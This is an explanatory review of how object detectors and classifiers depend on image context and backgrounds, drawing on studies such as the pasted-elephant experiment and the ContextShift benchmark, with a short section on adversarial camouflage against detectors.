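# How object detectors and human vision use context and background, and what this means for adversarial camouflage

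## What are context, object detection and camouflage?

Object detection is the task of finding and naming the objects in an image. An object detector is a program that does this and returns a labelled box for each object it reports. Biologists use detectors to count animals in drone photographs, and carmakers use them to find pedestrians in front of a driverless car. A detector learns from photographs in which things mostly appear in their usual places, so it learns about the surroundings as well as the objects. People use surroundings too, so a change of scene can affect both people and detectors, though not necessarily in the same way or to the same degree.

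In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) cut an elephant out of one photograph and pasted it into different positions in a photograph of a living room. Nobody looking at the result would overlook the elephant, but an object detector that was strong for its time missed it at several positions and labelled it a chair at one. At some positions, the detector also stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, although these objects had not changed and a person still sees them at once.

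Such failures happen only some of the time. In 29 images that Rosenfeld and colleagues scanned densely, the pasted object substantially changed the detector's output for the original objects at 20.6% of positions, but at only 4.5% when they counted just the positions where it covered none of them. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, replaced the whole background instead. They cut harbour seals out of 44 drone photographs from Glacier Bay and set them against 15 artificial scenes. Their detector missed the seals in 42 of the 660 composites, or 6.4%. It missed 31.8% on beaches, where seals are ordinary, but almost none in offices and city streets, so the strangeness of the setting cannot fully explain the failures. Sand sometimes obscured the seals' features, which might have slowed a person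 down too, but the study did not measure how well people find the same seals.

### Kinds of context

Context means everything in an image outside the object. Some definitions are wider. *Context in object detection* (Jamali, Davidsson and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 240 papers, also counts the time of day, the season and even features of the object itself. The narrower meaning suits experiments better because an experimenter can change the rest of the image without changing the object's pixels.

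Much of the vocabulary comes from the psychologist Irving Biederman, who with colleagues in 1982 described five relations between an object and its surroundings. Objects appear in some scenes and not others, have typical positions in those scenes, block the background behind them, rest on surfaces, and have familiar sizes relative to other things. Work on detectors has regrouped these relations, and it helps to distinguish five sources of information.

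The broadest kind of context is the type of scene. Researchers call an object congruent with a scene where it is usually found, such as a sofa in a living room, and incongruent with one where it is not, such as a sofa in a jungle. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measures this with a compatibility score, which shows whether an object class and a scene type occur together more or less often than expected by chance. The score is the normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI) and runs from −1 to 1. Pizza scores 0.87 with a pizzeria, about zero with an indoor pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden.

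Nearby objects also help identify an object. Jamali and colleagues give the example of a blurred keyboard, which is hard to identify alone but easy to identify in front of a monitor with a mouse beside it. Position helps too, since cars are found on roads and not in the sky. Relative size is also useful, but it is hard to judge in a flat picture, where a tree that looks smaller than an elephant may just be further away. Finally, the pixels just around the object, such as the grass along the edge of a cow, reveal less about the kind of place but determine how sharply the object's outline stands out.

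These sources are difficult to separate in practice, because a new background usually changes the scene, the neighbouring objects and the adjacent pixels at once. Zlotnikov and colleagues partly separate them. In one set of tests, they move, turn or resize an object within its own photograph, so the scene stays the same. In another, they place the object on new backgrounds that they have screened to contain no detectable objects. However, shrinking an object also removes detail from it, so a missed detection after shrinking is weak evidence about context.

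### What a detector reports

A classifier gives a whole image one label or a ranked list of labels. A detector also locates objects, and each detection consists of a box, a class and a confidence score. A detector can return no detections, so it may miss an object on an unusual background, where a classifier would still give a label, perhaps a wrong one. *ObjectCompose* (Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues, 2024) changed the backgrounds behind unchanged objects and found detectors moderately more robust than classifiers. The many findings about classifiers therefore need checking before they are applied to detectors.

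The arithmetic behind a detection is easiest to follow in YOLO, a family of fast detectors still in wide use. The original version, described in *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), lays a 7 × 7 grid over the image and proposes two boxes for each cell, 98 in all. Each box is a candidate object, and the detector later discards candidates with low scores. The network gives every candidate an objectness value, roughly the probability that the box holds an object of any kind. It also estimates class probabilities, which are how likely an object is to be a dog, a chair or a train, if there is one there. The network computes all these numbers in a single pass over the full image, so pixels well outside a box can influence them. The region that can influence one unit of a network is called its receptive field.

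The detector multiplies the two values to get a score and drops every candidate whose score falls below a confidence threshold. For example, a dog with an objectness of 0.9 and a class probability of 0.8 for "dog" scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is above a threshold of 0.25. If a new background lowers the objectness to 0.25 but leaves the class probability unchanged, the score falls to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 and the detector drops the dog. The network would still classify an object in that box as a dog, but its estimate that the box contains an object is now too low.

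(The example simplifies slightly. Redmon and colleagues also trained the objectness value to reflect how well the box fits. And more recent YOLO versions no longer compute objectness, as *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) points out; they score the classes directly. The threshold works the same way on that one number.)

Experimenters choose the threshold, and their choices vary widely. Zlotnikov and colleagues used 0.25, and the seal study used 0.40. *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* (Saha, Subramanya and colleagues, 2019) used 0.005. The dog with a score of 0.20 is a miss in the first two settings and a detection in the third. A detector can also miss an object because it produces no candidate box around it, and changing the threshold doesn't help with that. Zlotnikov and colleagues check for this by looking for any box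 in roughly the right place, however low its score.

The standard measure of whether a predicted box is in roughly the right place is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box share divided by the area that they cover together. If two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels are offset sideways by 20 pixels, they share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, which gives an IoU of 0.67. An offset of 50 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.33. The usual threshold is 0.5. A predicted box that meets the threshold and has the right class is a true positive. Any other predicted box is a false report (a false positive), and a real object without a matching box is a miss (a false negative).

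From these counts we can calculate precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a photograph contains ten seals and the detector draws eight boxes, six of them correct. Precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.6. On a different background, the same detector draws five boxes, all correct. Precision rises to 1.0, but recall falls to 0.5 because the detector finds one fewer seal. All five detectors that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested showed this pattern on new natural backgrounds, missing more objects and making fewer false reports.

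The usual summary score, mean average precision (mAP), combines both kinds of error into one number between 0 and 1. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) describes how evaluators calculate it. For each class, they rank the boxes from most to least confident, plot precision against recall down the list and measure the area under the curve. They then average the areas over the classes. *TargetFinder* (2026) describes both this simple version and a stricter one, which repeats the calculation at IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 and averages the results.

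mAP scores from different tests can't be compared directly. The first YOLO scored 0.634 on PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 object classes. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 0.409 to 0.575 for the five sizes of a current version on COCO, which has 80 classes and a stricter scoring rule, so the lower scores don't mean that detectors have got worse. mAP is also less suited to questions about hidden objects, because many false boxes can lower it even when every real object is detected. For this reason, Saha and colleagues removed false reports at the site of their attack before computing the score. Counts of missed objects are more informative where a study gives them.

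### Camouflage and attacks

The word "camouflage" covers techniques with different targets, and a third technique leaves the object alone altogether.

| Technique | Observer it targets | Pixels that change |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing camouflage | A human or animal eye | The object's surface, coloured and patterned to blend with the background |
| Adversarial camouflage | A detector | The object's surface, covered with a computed pattern |
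| Surroundings-only attack | A detector | The context only; every pixel of the object stays as it was |

Camouflage can affect observers other than the intended one, and concealing camouflage often works on detectors as well. *SeamCam* (2026) uses this to measure how well an animal blends in. It scores the animal by how poorly a detector and a segmentation model pick it out, and the scores agreed with human judgments in 78.82% of 2,290 paired comparisons. The detector gave low confidence scores to some animals with nothing in front of them because their coats matched the ground.

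Adversarial camouflage is designed to fool an object detector and need not hide anything from a person. The Voronoi paper computes splinter-like patterns in ordinary camouflage colours and applies them to the clothes of computer-rendered people. With the same night-time palette, average precision for "person" was 0.70 when the patches were arranged randomly and 0.26 when their arrangement was computed, so the arrangement caused the drop. The paper does not claim that the wearer would be harder for a human to spot.

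Some designers do want the pattern to pass unnoticed, but the terms they use for this can be ambiguous. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) call their painted vehicles "stealthy" to human observers, meaning that the paint looks natural in the scene and does not attract attention. This is much weaker than concealment, because an observer may see the car clearly and find nothing odd about it.

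In a surroundings-only attack, the computed pattern lies outside the object. Saha and colleagues placed a small square in the top-left corner of the image, covering less than 6% of the image's area, and used only images in which the square touched no object of the class under attack. *CBA* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) altered the ground around aircraft seen from above and left the aircraft unpainted. Such attacks need a random-noise control, in which the altered region holds random values, because any unusual background might make the detector miss the object. The living-room elephant and the seals on beaches were not attacks in this sense, because nobody computed the change to cause a miss.

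Computing an adversarial pattern usually requires access to a detector. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the detection score. The attacker changes the pixels slightly to lower the score, runs the detector again and repeats, often hundreds of times. In a transferred attack, the attacker does this on one model and then tries the result on another. The Voronoi patterns were computed using a single detector, YOLOv10b. When tested on several YOLO models, they lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37, with drops ranging from 0.18 to 0.51. These models all belong to one family, so the mean probably overstates the effect on an unrelated detector.

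### The comparison with people

White-box attacks complicate any comparison between detectors and people, because no one can calculate, pixel by pixel, how to make a particular person overlook a cup. Any adversarial image shown to a person is a transferred attack, computed against a machine. If the machine fails and the person does not, part of the difference may be that the attack was optimized for the machine. Saha and colleagues write that humans are rarely fooled by additions that do not overlap the object. This is plausible, but they state it as background and did not test it.

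Context dependence is how much an observer's answer about an object changes when only the context changes. Detectors may depend on context more than people do, or in a different way. If they depend on it more, the same change of scene should cause more errors in detectors than in people looking at the same images. If they depend on it differently, both might make a similar number of errors, but on different images or of different kinds. Rosenfeld and colleagues note, from earlier research, that people can recognise objects out of context but need more time to do it. A detector spends much the same computation on a seal in an office as on a seal on ice, so any effect of the background has to appear in its boxes and scores rather than in extra time.

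## How do pixels outside an object change what a detector reports?

When a detector scores a dog on a sofa, it uses values that already combine information from the dog and the sofa. Early layers of the network combine pixels over wide areas. Many detectors then collect evidence from rectangles that contain background, and transformer detectors combine information from the whole image. A final clean-up step can also remove one box because of another. All of this can happen in a detector that has never learned that dogs are often found on sofas, so finding out whether it has learned this requires separate evidence.

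### Receptive fields

Most detectors begin with a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum over a small window of the layer below, often 3 × 3 values. The neighbouring unit does the same with the window shifted by one or more steps, a distance called the stride. If a first-layer unit depends on 3 × 3 pixels, a second-layer unit depends on 3 × 3 of those units, which together cover more pixels. The area of the image that a unit depends on therefore grows with each layer.

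Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for the width r of this area, the receptive field. With k for the window width and s for the stride in each layer, it reads:

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)s₁ + (k₃ − 1)s₁s₂ + …

After five layers with 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 2, each unit can be affected by a square of the image 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 pixels wide. A cup 20 pixels wide fills about a tenth of that square, so about 90% of the pixels that can affect a unit centred on the cup are context. The squares are much larger in real networks. Araujo and colleagues list widths of 212 pixels for VGG-16, 483 for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, which is wider than most test photographs.

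These widths overstate the practical reach, because central pixels affect a unit through many more paths than pixels at the edge. For a single row of pixels and two layers with windows three pixels wide and a stride of 1, the field is five pixels wide. The middle pixel has three paths to the unit, the pixels beside it have two each, and the outermost pixels have one each. With five such layers, the middle pixel has 51 paths and the outermost pixels still have one each.

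Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, proved that, under simplifying assumptions about the weights, a pixel's influence falls off from the centre of the field as a Gaussian (a bell curve). The theoretical field grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the effective field grows only with the square root of that number. In a network for labelling street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 after, when it covered only about 7% of the theoretical area.

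"Effective" here refers only to how much a unit's output responds to a very small change in each pixel, which is what Luo and colleagues measured. An elephant pasted into the outer part of the receptive field greatly changes thousands of pixels, so it may affect the output even where each pixel has little effect.

### Rectangular regions

Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose rectangular regions that may contain an object and then classify each region. To classify a region, the detector divides it into smaller windows and keeps the strongest feature value in each. Few objects are rectangular, so the region usually includes some background. A triangular road sign, for example, fills only half of its bounding box. Each feature value also depends on a receptive field, the area of the image that can affect it, which may extend well beyond the box.

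Rosenfeld and colleagues call the resulting mixture feature interference, and suspect that it lies behind most of the failures in their elephant study. They demonstrate it with a partly visible cat that YOLOv3, a one-stage detector, labelled a zebra. YOLOv3 classifies an object from the features of a single grid cell and does not pool over a rectangle, but the cell's receptive field takes in the surroundings all the same. They masked the image in steps:

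1. They set every pixel outside the cat's box to zero, and the label stayed "zebra".
2. They also set the pixels inside the box to zero, except for those of the cat. The label changed to "cat".
3. They filled the area outside the box with random noise, and the label changed to "dog".

The first two steps trace the zebra label to background inside the box. The third shows that pixels outside the box can also change the label. This evidence comes from only one cat and one detector, and a cat on a black field is itself an unusual image, but the test is a convincing demonstration that outside pixels can have this effect.

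### Attention across the whole image

Transformer detectors can combine information from distant parts of an image in a single step. DETR, the 2020 design that gave this family its name, first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors called tokens, one for each block of 32 × 32 pixels. An encoder lets every token exchange information with every other token, a process called self-attention. A decoder then uses a fixed set of learned vectors, called object queries, each of which can produce one box.

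Each query gathers information from the tokens through cross-attention, which *EIVE* (Xiang, Li and Dai, 2026) describes step by step. The query gets a matching score with every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax gives even a badly matching token a positive weight (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026, *Inhibited Self-Attention*).

Small weights can add up. An image of 800 × 800 pixels has 25 × 25 = 625 tokens. Suppose that an object covers 25 of them, that each of these scores 4, and that the 600 background tokens score 0. Softmax then gives each object token about 55 times the weight of a background token, yet the background still holds 31% of the total. (The scores are invented, and a trained detector may separate object and background more sharply.)

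Later designs such as Deformable DETR sample only a few points per query. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) gives the number per attention head as four for a single feature map and sixteen for several. Sampling fewer points reduces computation, but it can't exclude the background, because each sampled token already carries information from elsewhere in the image.

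Hütten and colleagues also tested how much trained detectors rely on these exchanges by setting random portions of the attention weights to zero. Zeroing half of the weights in the encoder's self-attention lowered DETR's classification score by 29 percentage points and its box-accuracy score by 39. Deformable DETR's scores fell about half as much. However, DETR's designers had earlier trained a version without the encoder, and its mAP was only 3.9 points lower, so a detector can learn to do largely without one. Neither experiment isolates the effect of context, because tokens within one object also exchange information with each other.

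A large attention weight on a region does not establish that a model's answer depended on that region. Van der Wal and colleagues, for example, show photographs that a transformer classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence while much of its attention fell on the background. Xiang and colleagues review work in which plain attention maps often failed to reflect the basis of a decision. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) argues that the only way to settle the matter is to change a component and see whether the output changes. The cat experiment applied this kind of test to pixels.

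### Suppression of overlapping boxes

A detector usually produces several candidate boxes around the same object. Many designs remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes boxes that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

For example, two chairs stand side by side, and their boxes are equally tall and 100 pixels wide. The first box starts at pixel 0 and scores 0.8, and the second starts at pixel 40 and scores 0.5. A stray box of the same size starts at pixel 20 and scores 0.6. The chairs' boxes have an IoU of 0.43 with each other, and the stray box has an IoU of 0.67 with each. If the limit is 0.5, the detector removes the stray box because it overlaps too much with the first chair's higher-scoring box, and it keeps both chairs' boxes.

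Now a pasted object covers part of the first chair and lowers its score to 0.55. The stray box now ranks first, so the suppression step deletes both of the others. The detector reports one badly placed chair instead of two, although the pasted object does not touch the second chair. Rosenfeld and colleagues propose that longer chains of this kind may affect the detection of distant objects, but they did not test this by switching off the suppression step.

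DETR has no such step. Its queries compete through self-attention in the decoder (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026), and each can adjust its prediction to those of the others (*LP-DETR*, 2025), so one object can still affect the box around another. Hütten and colleagues found that damage to this part of DETR had little effect, but their scoring left out boxes that matched no real object, so it could not detect extra duplicates.

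### The elephant experiments

Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos used five detectors. The one that missed the elephant, a Faster R-CNN, was the best of the five. Its mAP of 0.43 on COCO is near the bottom of the range reported for YOLO26 today. The researchers cut out each added object along its outline, so no background came with it. Other objects caused errors too. When they added a keyboard to a photograph of hot dogs, the detector relabelled a partly covered hot dog as a sandwich and a doughnut. With the keyboard elsewhere, it reported a teddy bear in place of another hot dog.

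The table shows the share of placements that changed the detections of the original objects in the 29 densely scanned images. Each successive criterion requires the old and new boxes to overlap more closely.

| Placements counted | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20.6% | 31.3% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| New object covers at most 20% of any original object | 6.7% | 8.2% | 22.6% | 51.3% |
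| New object covers no original object | 4.5% | 4.95% | 9% | 22.4% |

The fall from 20.6% to 4.5% suggests that most of the serious changes came from covering objects, which can hinder a person too. The bottom row is the best evidence about context. Its last column mostly reflects slight shifts in the boxes, which hardly matter in practice.

The 4.5% figure may be too low, depending on what the overlap criterion applies to. The paper's text applies it to the average overlap across all objects in an image, but the table caption applies it to each pair of boxes. If the text is right, a detector that lost one of four objects and kept the other three perfectly would score 0.75 and count as unaffected at a threshold of 0.5. The sample is also small, since the thousands of placements all come from 29 photographs.

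Some of these errors may come from the pasting itself. A cut-out object has an abrupt edge rarely found in photographs, and Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that detectors may react to it. They also copied objects to a second position within the same photograph, so that the object and the scene were certain to occur together, and errors still appeared. In one case, the detector labelled a copy of a cow's foot as a remote control when it lay near a television. This weakens the idea that strange combinations cause all of the errors, but it does not rule out the edges as a cause, because the copies had them too.

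The finding that outside pixels affect detection holds even if pasted edges cause the effect. If the elephant's edge makes the detector lose a book across the room, something outside the book has still changed the result for the book. But pasted edges cast doubt on the further conclusion that the detector lost the book because elephants and books don't go together. Unedited photographs are better evidence for that conclusion, and Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detection varies with scene compatibility in those as well.

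### Maps of the pixels that matter

Pasting tests one change at a time. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced D-RISE, which searches the whole image for regions that a given detection depends on and needs no access to the detector's internals.

D-RISE covers random parts of the image, typically with 5,000 different masks that each hide about half of it, and runs the detector on every masked version. In each version, it finds the candidate detection most similar to the original. It scores similarity by multiplying the IoU of the two boxes, the agreement between their class probabilities and, if the detector computes it, the new candidate's objectness. It then adds up all the masks, each weighted by its best score. In the resulting map, the bright regions are those that were usually visible when the detector still produced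 a similar detection.

The maps for sinks were bright above the sink, where the tap usually is, although the tap lay outside the labelled box. Ski poles helped the detector find skis. In one photograph, the surroundings of a television led the detector to call it a microwave. D-RISE can also map an object that the detector missed, because the user can supply any box and label. For one missed backpack, the map was still bright at the straps, so the detector had responded to part of the backpack without reporting it.

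Context was rarely the strongest evidence. The brightest point on the map lay inside the bounding box for 96.6% of YOLOv3's detections and on the object itself for 84.6%. The 12-point difference could come from background inside the box, though the masks are coarse enough to misplace a point near an object's edge.

To test the method on a case where they knew the answer, Petsiuk and colleagues added a coloured dot at one corner of the box around every fire hydrant in the training photographs. They did the same for stop signs, then trained YOLOv3 on the altered photographs. On photographs without dots, its mAP for the two classes fell by a relative 11% and 13%. When they moved the dot onto empty background, the detector could report a hydrant there, and the map correctly highlighted the dot.

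Hiding a region that is bright on the map tends to weaken the detection, but the map cannot show which property of that region mattered. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) argues that such maps often just resemble the predicted box, which tells the user little about what the detector recognised inside it. The masked images are also unlike any photograph, so part of the effect may come from the masks themselves. The final map is a sum over thousands of masks, so it can obscure cases where two regions matter only in combination.

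### Influence and learned association

Pixels outside an object can influence its detection even if the detector has not learned which scenes and neighbours the object usually has, because influence requires only a connection between the pixels and the output. The street-scene network had an effective field about 100 pixels wide before training, when its weights were still random. Similarly, the random noise that changed a cat's label to "dog" did not depict a place where dogs live.

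If the detector has learned an association, the effect of the surroundings should follow the pattern of the training photographs. The effect of the fire-hydrant dot does, since the experimenters put that pattern in the photographs themselves. The tap is also a good candidate for a learned association. The random masks covered the areas above and below the sinks equally often, so disruption alone would not obviously make the area above matter more.

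It is less clear why the detector sometimes missed the elephant. If it had only learned that elephants don't belong in living rooms, it should have been less confident about the elephant at every position. Instead, it detected the elephant at some positions and missed it at others, which looks more like accidental interference between features. Both could contribute. A steady penalty for the wrong room might bring the elephant's score close to the detection threshold, where small effects of position would determine whether the detector reported it.

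Comparing detection rates across different photographs can mislead, because the objects may differ as well as the backgrounds. In *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection*, Vonder Haar, Elvira and colleagues (2024) tested a YOLOv8 detector on emergency vehicles, with 43 photographs in each test set. The detector found 34 of 54 vehicles (63%) in an ordinary set and 40 of 48 (83%) in a set where buildings were visible. They conclude that buildings contributed to the detections, but the vehicles near buildings may also have been larger, closer or less hidden. A stronger test would have compared the same photographs with and without the buildings.

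In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that current transformer detectors learn associations between objects. They used NPMI to measure how often pairs of object classes appear together in COCO's training photographs, relative to chance. A toaster, for example, appears with a microwave much more often than with a car. For each class, they then compared test photographs containing its most typical partners with photographs containing its least typical ones. Average precision was lower with atypical partners by 9.5 points for one version of Co-DINO, 5.4 for a larger version, and 6.3 for Grounding DINO, which finds objects from text descriptions.

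These are also different photographs, so the objects with atypical neighbours may have been harder to detect for other reasons. Gairola and colleagues therefore generated 5,523 artificial scenes in which they controlled the number and kind of neighbours. Between scenes with no neighbours and scenes with four, Co-DINO's average precision fell by 5.3 points (from 90.8 to 85.5) when the neighbours were typical and by 10.6 points (from 87.9 to 77.3) when they were atypical. Clutter may account for the first drop, but it does not easily explain why the second is twice as large. Poor rendering is an unlikely explanation, since human raters who checked an earlier version of the scenes found no consistent difference in quality between those with typical neighbours and those with atypical ones.

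Some designers want detectors to use the background more. In *Don't let the information slip away*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that the YOLO and DETR families neglect it, and they built Association DETR to exploit it. They report state-of-the-art results on COCO. But objects appear in similar settings, such as toasters beside microwaves, in both the training and test photographs of COCO, so a higher score doesn't show how well the detector would recognize a toaster in a car.

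## What happens to recognition when the background is removed or replaced?

To test how well a model recognises a toaster in a car, experimenters can cut the toaster out of a kitchen photograph and paste it into a photograph of a car. As with the living-room elephant, the pasting itself may affect the result, and separating its effect from that of the new surroundings is much of the difficulty in this research. Researchers ran such tests on classifiers before they ran them systematically on detectors, and the largest experiments still use classifiers.

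### Classifiers on borrowed backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle. They automatically cut out each object and pasted it onto the background of another photograph. In one version, the new background came from the same class, so a dog was placed on the background of another dog photograph. In the other, it came from a randomly chosen class. Both versions show marks from the cutting and pasting, so the difference in recognition accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

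The classifier ResNet-50 labelled 96.2% of the original photographs correctly, 82.3% of the composites with a background from the same class, and 76.3% of those with a random background. Misleading backgrounds therefore lowered accuracy by 6 points. The other 14 points of the drop came from the crude cut-outs and the loss of each object's original setting. Without the same-class composites, the whole 20-point drop would have seemed to come from misleading backgrounds. Across the models trained on all of ImageNet, the accuracy gap between the two kinds of composite ranged from 6 to 14 points.

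Xiao and colleagues also tested the worst case by searching many backgrounds for ones that would mislead a classifier. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background in the collection made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. An ordinary change of scene causes far fewer errors.

They found that more accurate models coped better with changed backgrounds, but progress has not yet removed the problem. Across five families of current models, Gairola and colleagues measured gaps of 5 to 11 points between objects with typical and atypical neighbours. Larger models had smaller gaps, but more training data did not help. The largest gap, 11.0 points, was for OpenCLIP, a classifier trained on image-caption pairs.

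### Mismatch by degrees

Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark that treats the mismatch between object and background as a matter of degree. They removed the object from each of 1,137 scenes, filled the hole with generated scenery and checked each result by eye. The benchmark also includes 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 classes. Any object can go on any background, which allows about 14 million combinations. They tested 953,862 of these on 35 classifiers.

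Bersch and colleagues use the classifiers' own weights to measure how badly an object and a background mismatch. A classifier stores a list of weights for each class and compares it with the features of an image. The distance between two classes is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their weights, so classes with similar weights have a distance near 0. Bersch and colleagues average this distance over ten classifiers. For each background, they then rank all the object classes by their distance from the class that the scene originally held. For example, other birds rank as close when the scene originally held a hen.

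Placing objects on plain black, plain white or random-texture backgrounds lowered the models' accuracy by about 12 to 16 points compared with the original photographs, so the models relied mainly on the object but got some help from the scene. When shown backgrounds with no object, six representative models chose the missing object's class 13.3% of the time on average, where chance is 0.1%. About a quarter of their wrong guesses were among the 25 classes closest to the right one, roughly nine times the share that shuffled labels would produce.

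When the researchers recombined objects and backgrounds, accuracy fell as the distance grew. All 35 models did worse on the most distant pairs than on the closest, by about 9 to 19 points and by 14.5 on average. Every image in this comparison is a composite, so pasted edges alone cannot produce the trend. Objects might still have been smaller or harder to recognise at large distances, so the researchers measured 18 properties of the composites, including size, position and outline. None alone could account for more than 3% of the decline. After the researchers also allowed for the difficulty of each background and each cut-out, 9.9 of the 14.5 points remained.

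The decline is an average over backgrounds, and 76 of the 260 scenes showed the reverse trend, with accuracy tending to rise as the object became less related to the scene. Natural landscapes usually showed the decline, while rooms, roads and other human settings more often showed the reverse. Bersch and colleagues suggest that landscapes create stronger expectations about which objects belong there, but have not tested this.

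The result also depends on how the researchers measured distance. Three models that had played no part in building the scale gave a similar decline of 12.0 points once the researchers had trained them to tell the classes apart. But accuracy fell and then recovered when they ranked the same composites by how alike the example images of two classes look, or by distance in WordNet, a database of word meanings. So the steady decline holds for the distinctions that classifiers learn, but not for every reasonable measure of how out of place an object is.

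### Right answers that the model loses

A model may mislabel an image because it failed to identify the object, or because it identified the object but the background had more influence on the final label. To find out which, Bersch and colleagues examined ViT-B/16, a transformer classifier that divides an image into 196 patches and combines information from them in a summary token, which determines the label. They applied the final classification step to each patch as well as to the summary token, to get a separate label for the image from every patch.

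The model labelled 57.2% of 75,000 composites correctly. In another 14.1%, or about a third of all errors, the final answer was wrong even though at least 20 patches gave the correct label. The correct class usually ranked second in these errors and was among the top five in 98.7% of them. The number of patches giving the correct label grew to about 142 by the end of the network in the clearest correct cases, but stopped at around 54 in these errors.

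The researchers recovered some of these answers by swapping the first and second choices when the two were nearly tied, their classes were dissimilar, and the patches supporting the second choice were closer together. The swap recovered 4,277 lost answers but made 456 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 5.7 points. However, they had tuned the rule on the same images, and it raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers.

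Lost answers explain only a small part of the decline with distance. In most of the additional errors, few patches produced the object's label. A patch that covers the object may already contain background information, mixed in through self-attention, by the time it produces a label.

### Five detectors on new backgrounds

ContextShift, the benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues, applies similar changes to detectors. It covers the two-stage Faster R-CNN, the one-stage YOLO26M, and three transformer designs called Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE. Starting from 4,952 COCO photographs, the researchers changed the context in three ways:

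- **Geometric changes.** They moved, rotated, shrank or enlarged one object within its own photograph, and a program filled the hole it left.
- **Synthetic backgrounds.** They replaced everything around the objects with a solid colour, a smooth gradient or soft, cloudy noise.
- **Natural backgrounds.** They took 1,079 photographs that each contained a single object, from 30 classes, and pasted each object onto 30 scenes from Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 scene types. This gave 32,370 composites.

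They chose the natural backgrounds to run from the least to the most compatible with the object. To score compatibility, they ran another detector over about 1.8 million Places365 photographs and recorded which object classes appeared in which scene types. From these counts they computed NPMI:

NPMI = log₂ [P(both) / (P(object) × P(scene))] ÷ [−log₂ P(both)]

For example, suppose an object appears in 10% of photographs, a scene type makes up 2% of them, and 1% show the object in that scene. If the two were unrelated, 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.2% of photographs would show both, so the pair occurs five times as often as expected by chance. The numerator is log₂ 5 = 2.32 and the denominator is −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64, so the score is about 0.35. If only 0.2% of photographs showed both, the score would be zero. At 0.05%, a quarter of the chance rate, it would be −0.18.

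The table shows the change from the original photographs, averaged over the five detectors. For the geometric changes, the average includes only the object that the researchers altered.

| Change | Misses | Range across detectors | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating | +94% | +62% to +147% | +6% |
| Shrinking | +106% | +41% to +168% | −18% |
| Enlarging | −9% | −12% to −5% | +5% |
| Moving | +16% | 0% to +41% | −20% |
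| Solid colour | +13% | −3% to +43% | −41% |
| Smooth gradient | +20% | +6% to +51% | −37% |
| Cloudy noise | +32% | +11% to +67% | −52% |
| Natural background | +162% | +90% to +227% | −47% |

(The paper's own summary prints the figure for moving an object as −16.4%, but its results for the individual detectors average +16.4%.)

On natural backgrounds, the detectors also produced 31% to 44% fewer boxes in total, and they mostly missed objects instead of mislabelling them.

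The choice of backgrounds limits what the fall in false reports can show. Zlotnikov and colleagues screened out any background in which they could detect an object, so the new scenes contained little that a detector could report falsely, and a solid colour contains nothing. False reports did not fall in the same way in unedited photographs. Faster R-CNN, RF-DETR and YOLO26M made 1% to 8% more false reports on objects in the least compatible scenes than on those in moderately compatible ones.

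### How large is the rise in misses?

The seriousness of a 227% rise in missed objects depends on how many the detector missed to begin with. A copy of YOLO26M that Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained for a separate experiment missed 0.123 objects per unedited photograph. If the original model started from the same rate, its 159% rise would take it from about 12 misses per hundred photographs to about 32. That would be a serious loss, though the detector would still find two objects out of three.

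Faster R-CNN, whose misses rose by 227%, must also have started from a low miss rate. Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) found in *What's in the Black Box?* that a version of it missed 28.8% of all objects in the same COCO photographs. A 227% rise from that rate would mean missing 94% of them, yet the detector kept 89% of its average precision on the new backgrounds. Photographs with a single object are probably much easier than crowded ones, which would help explain the low starting rate. In a second test, Zlotnikov and colleagues used all 4,952 photographs and scored one randomly chosen object in each. Misses then rose by only between 24% and 72%.

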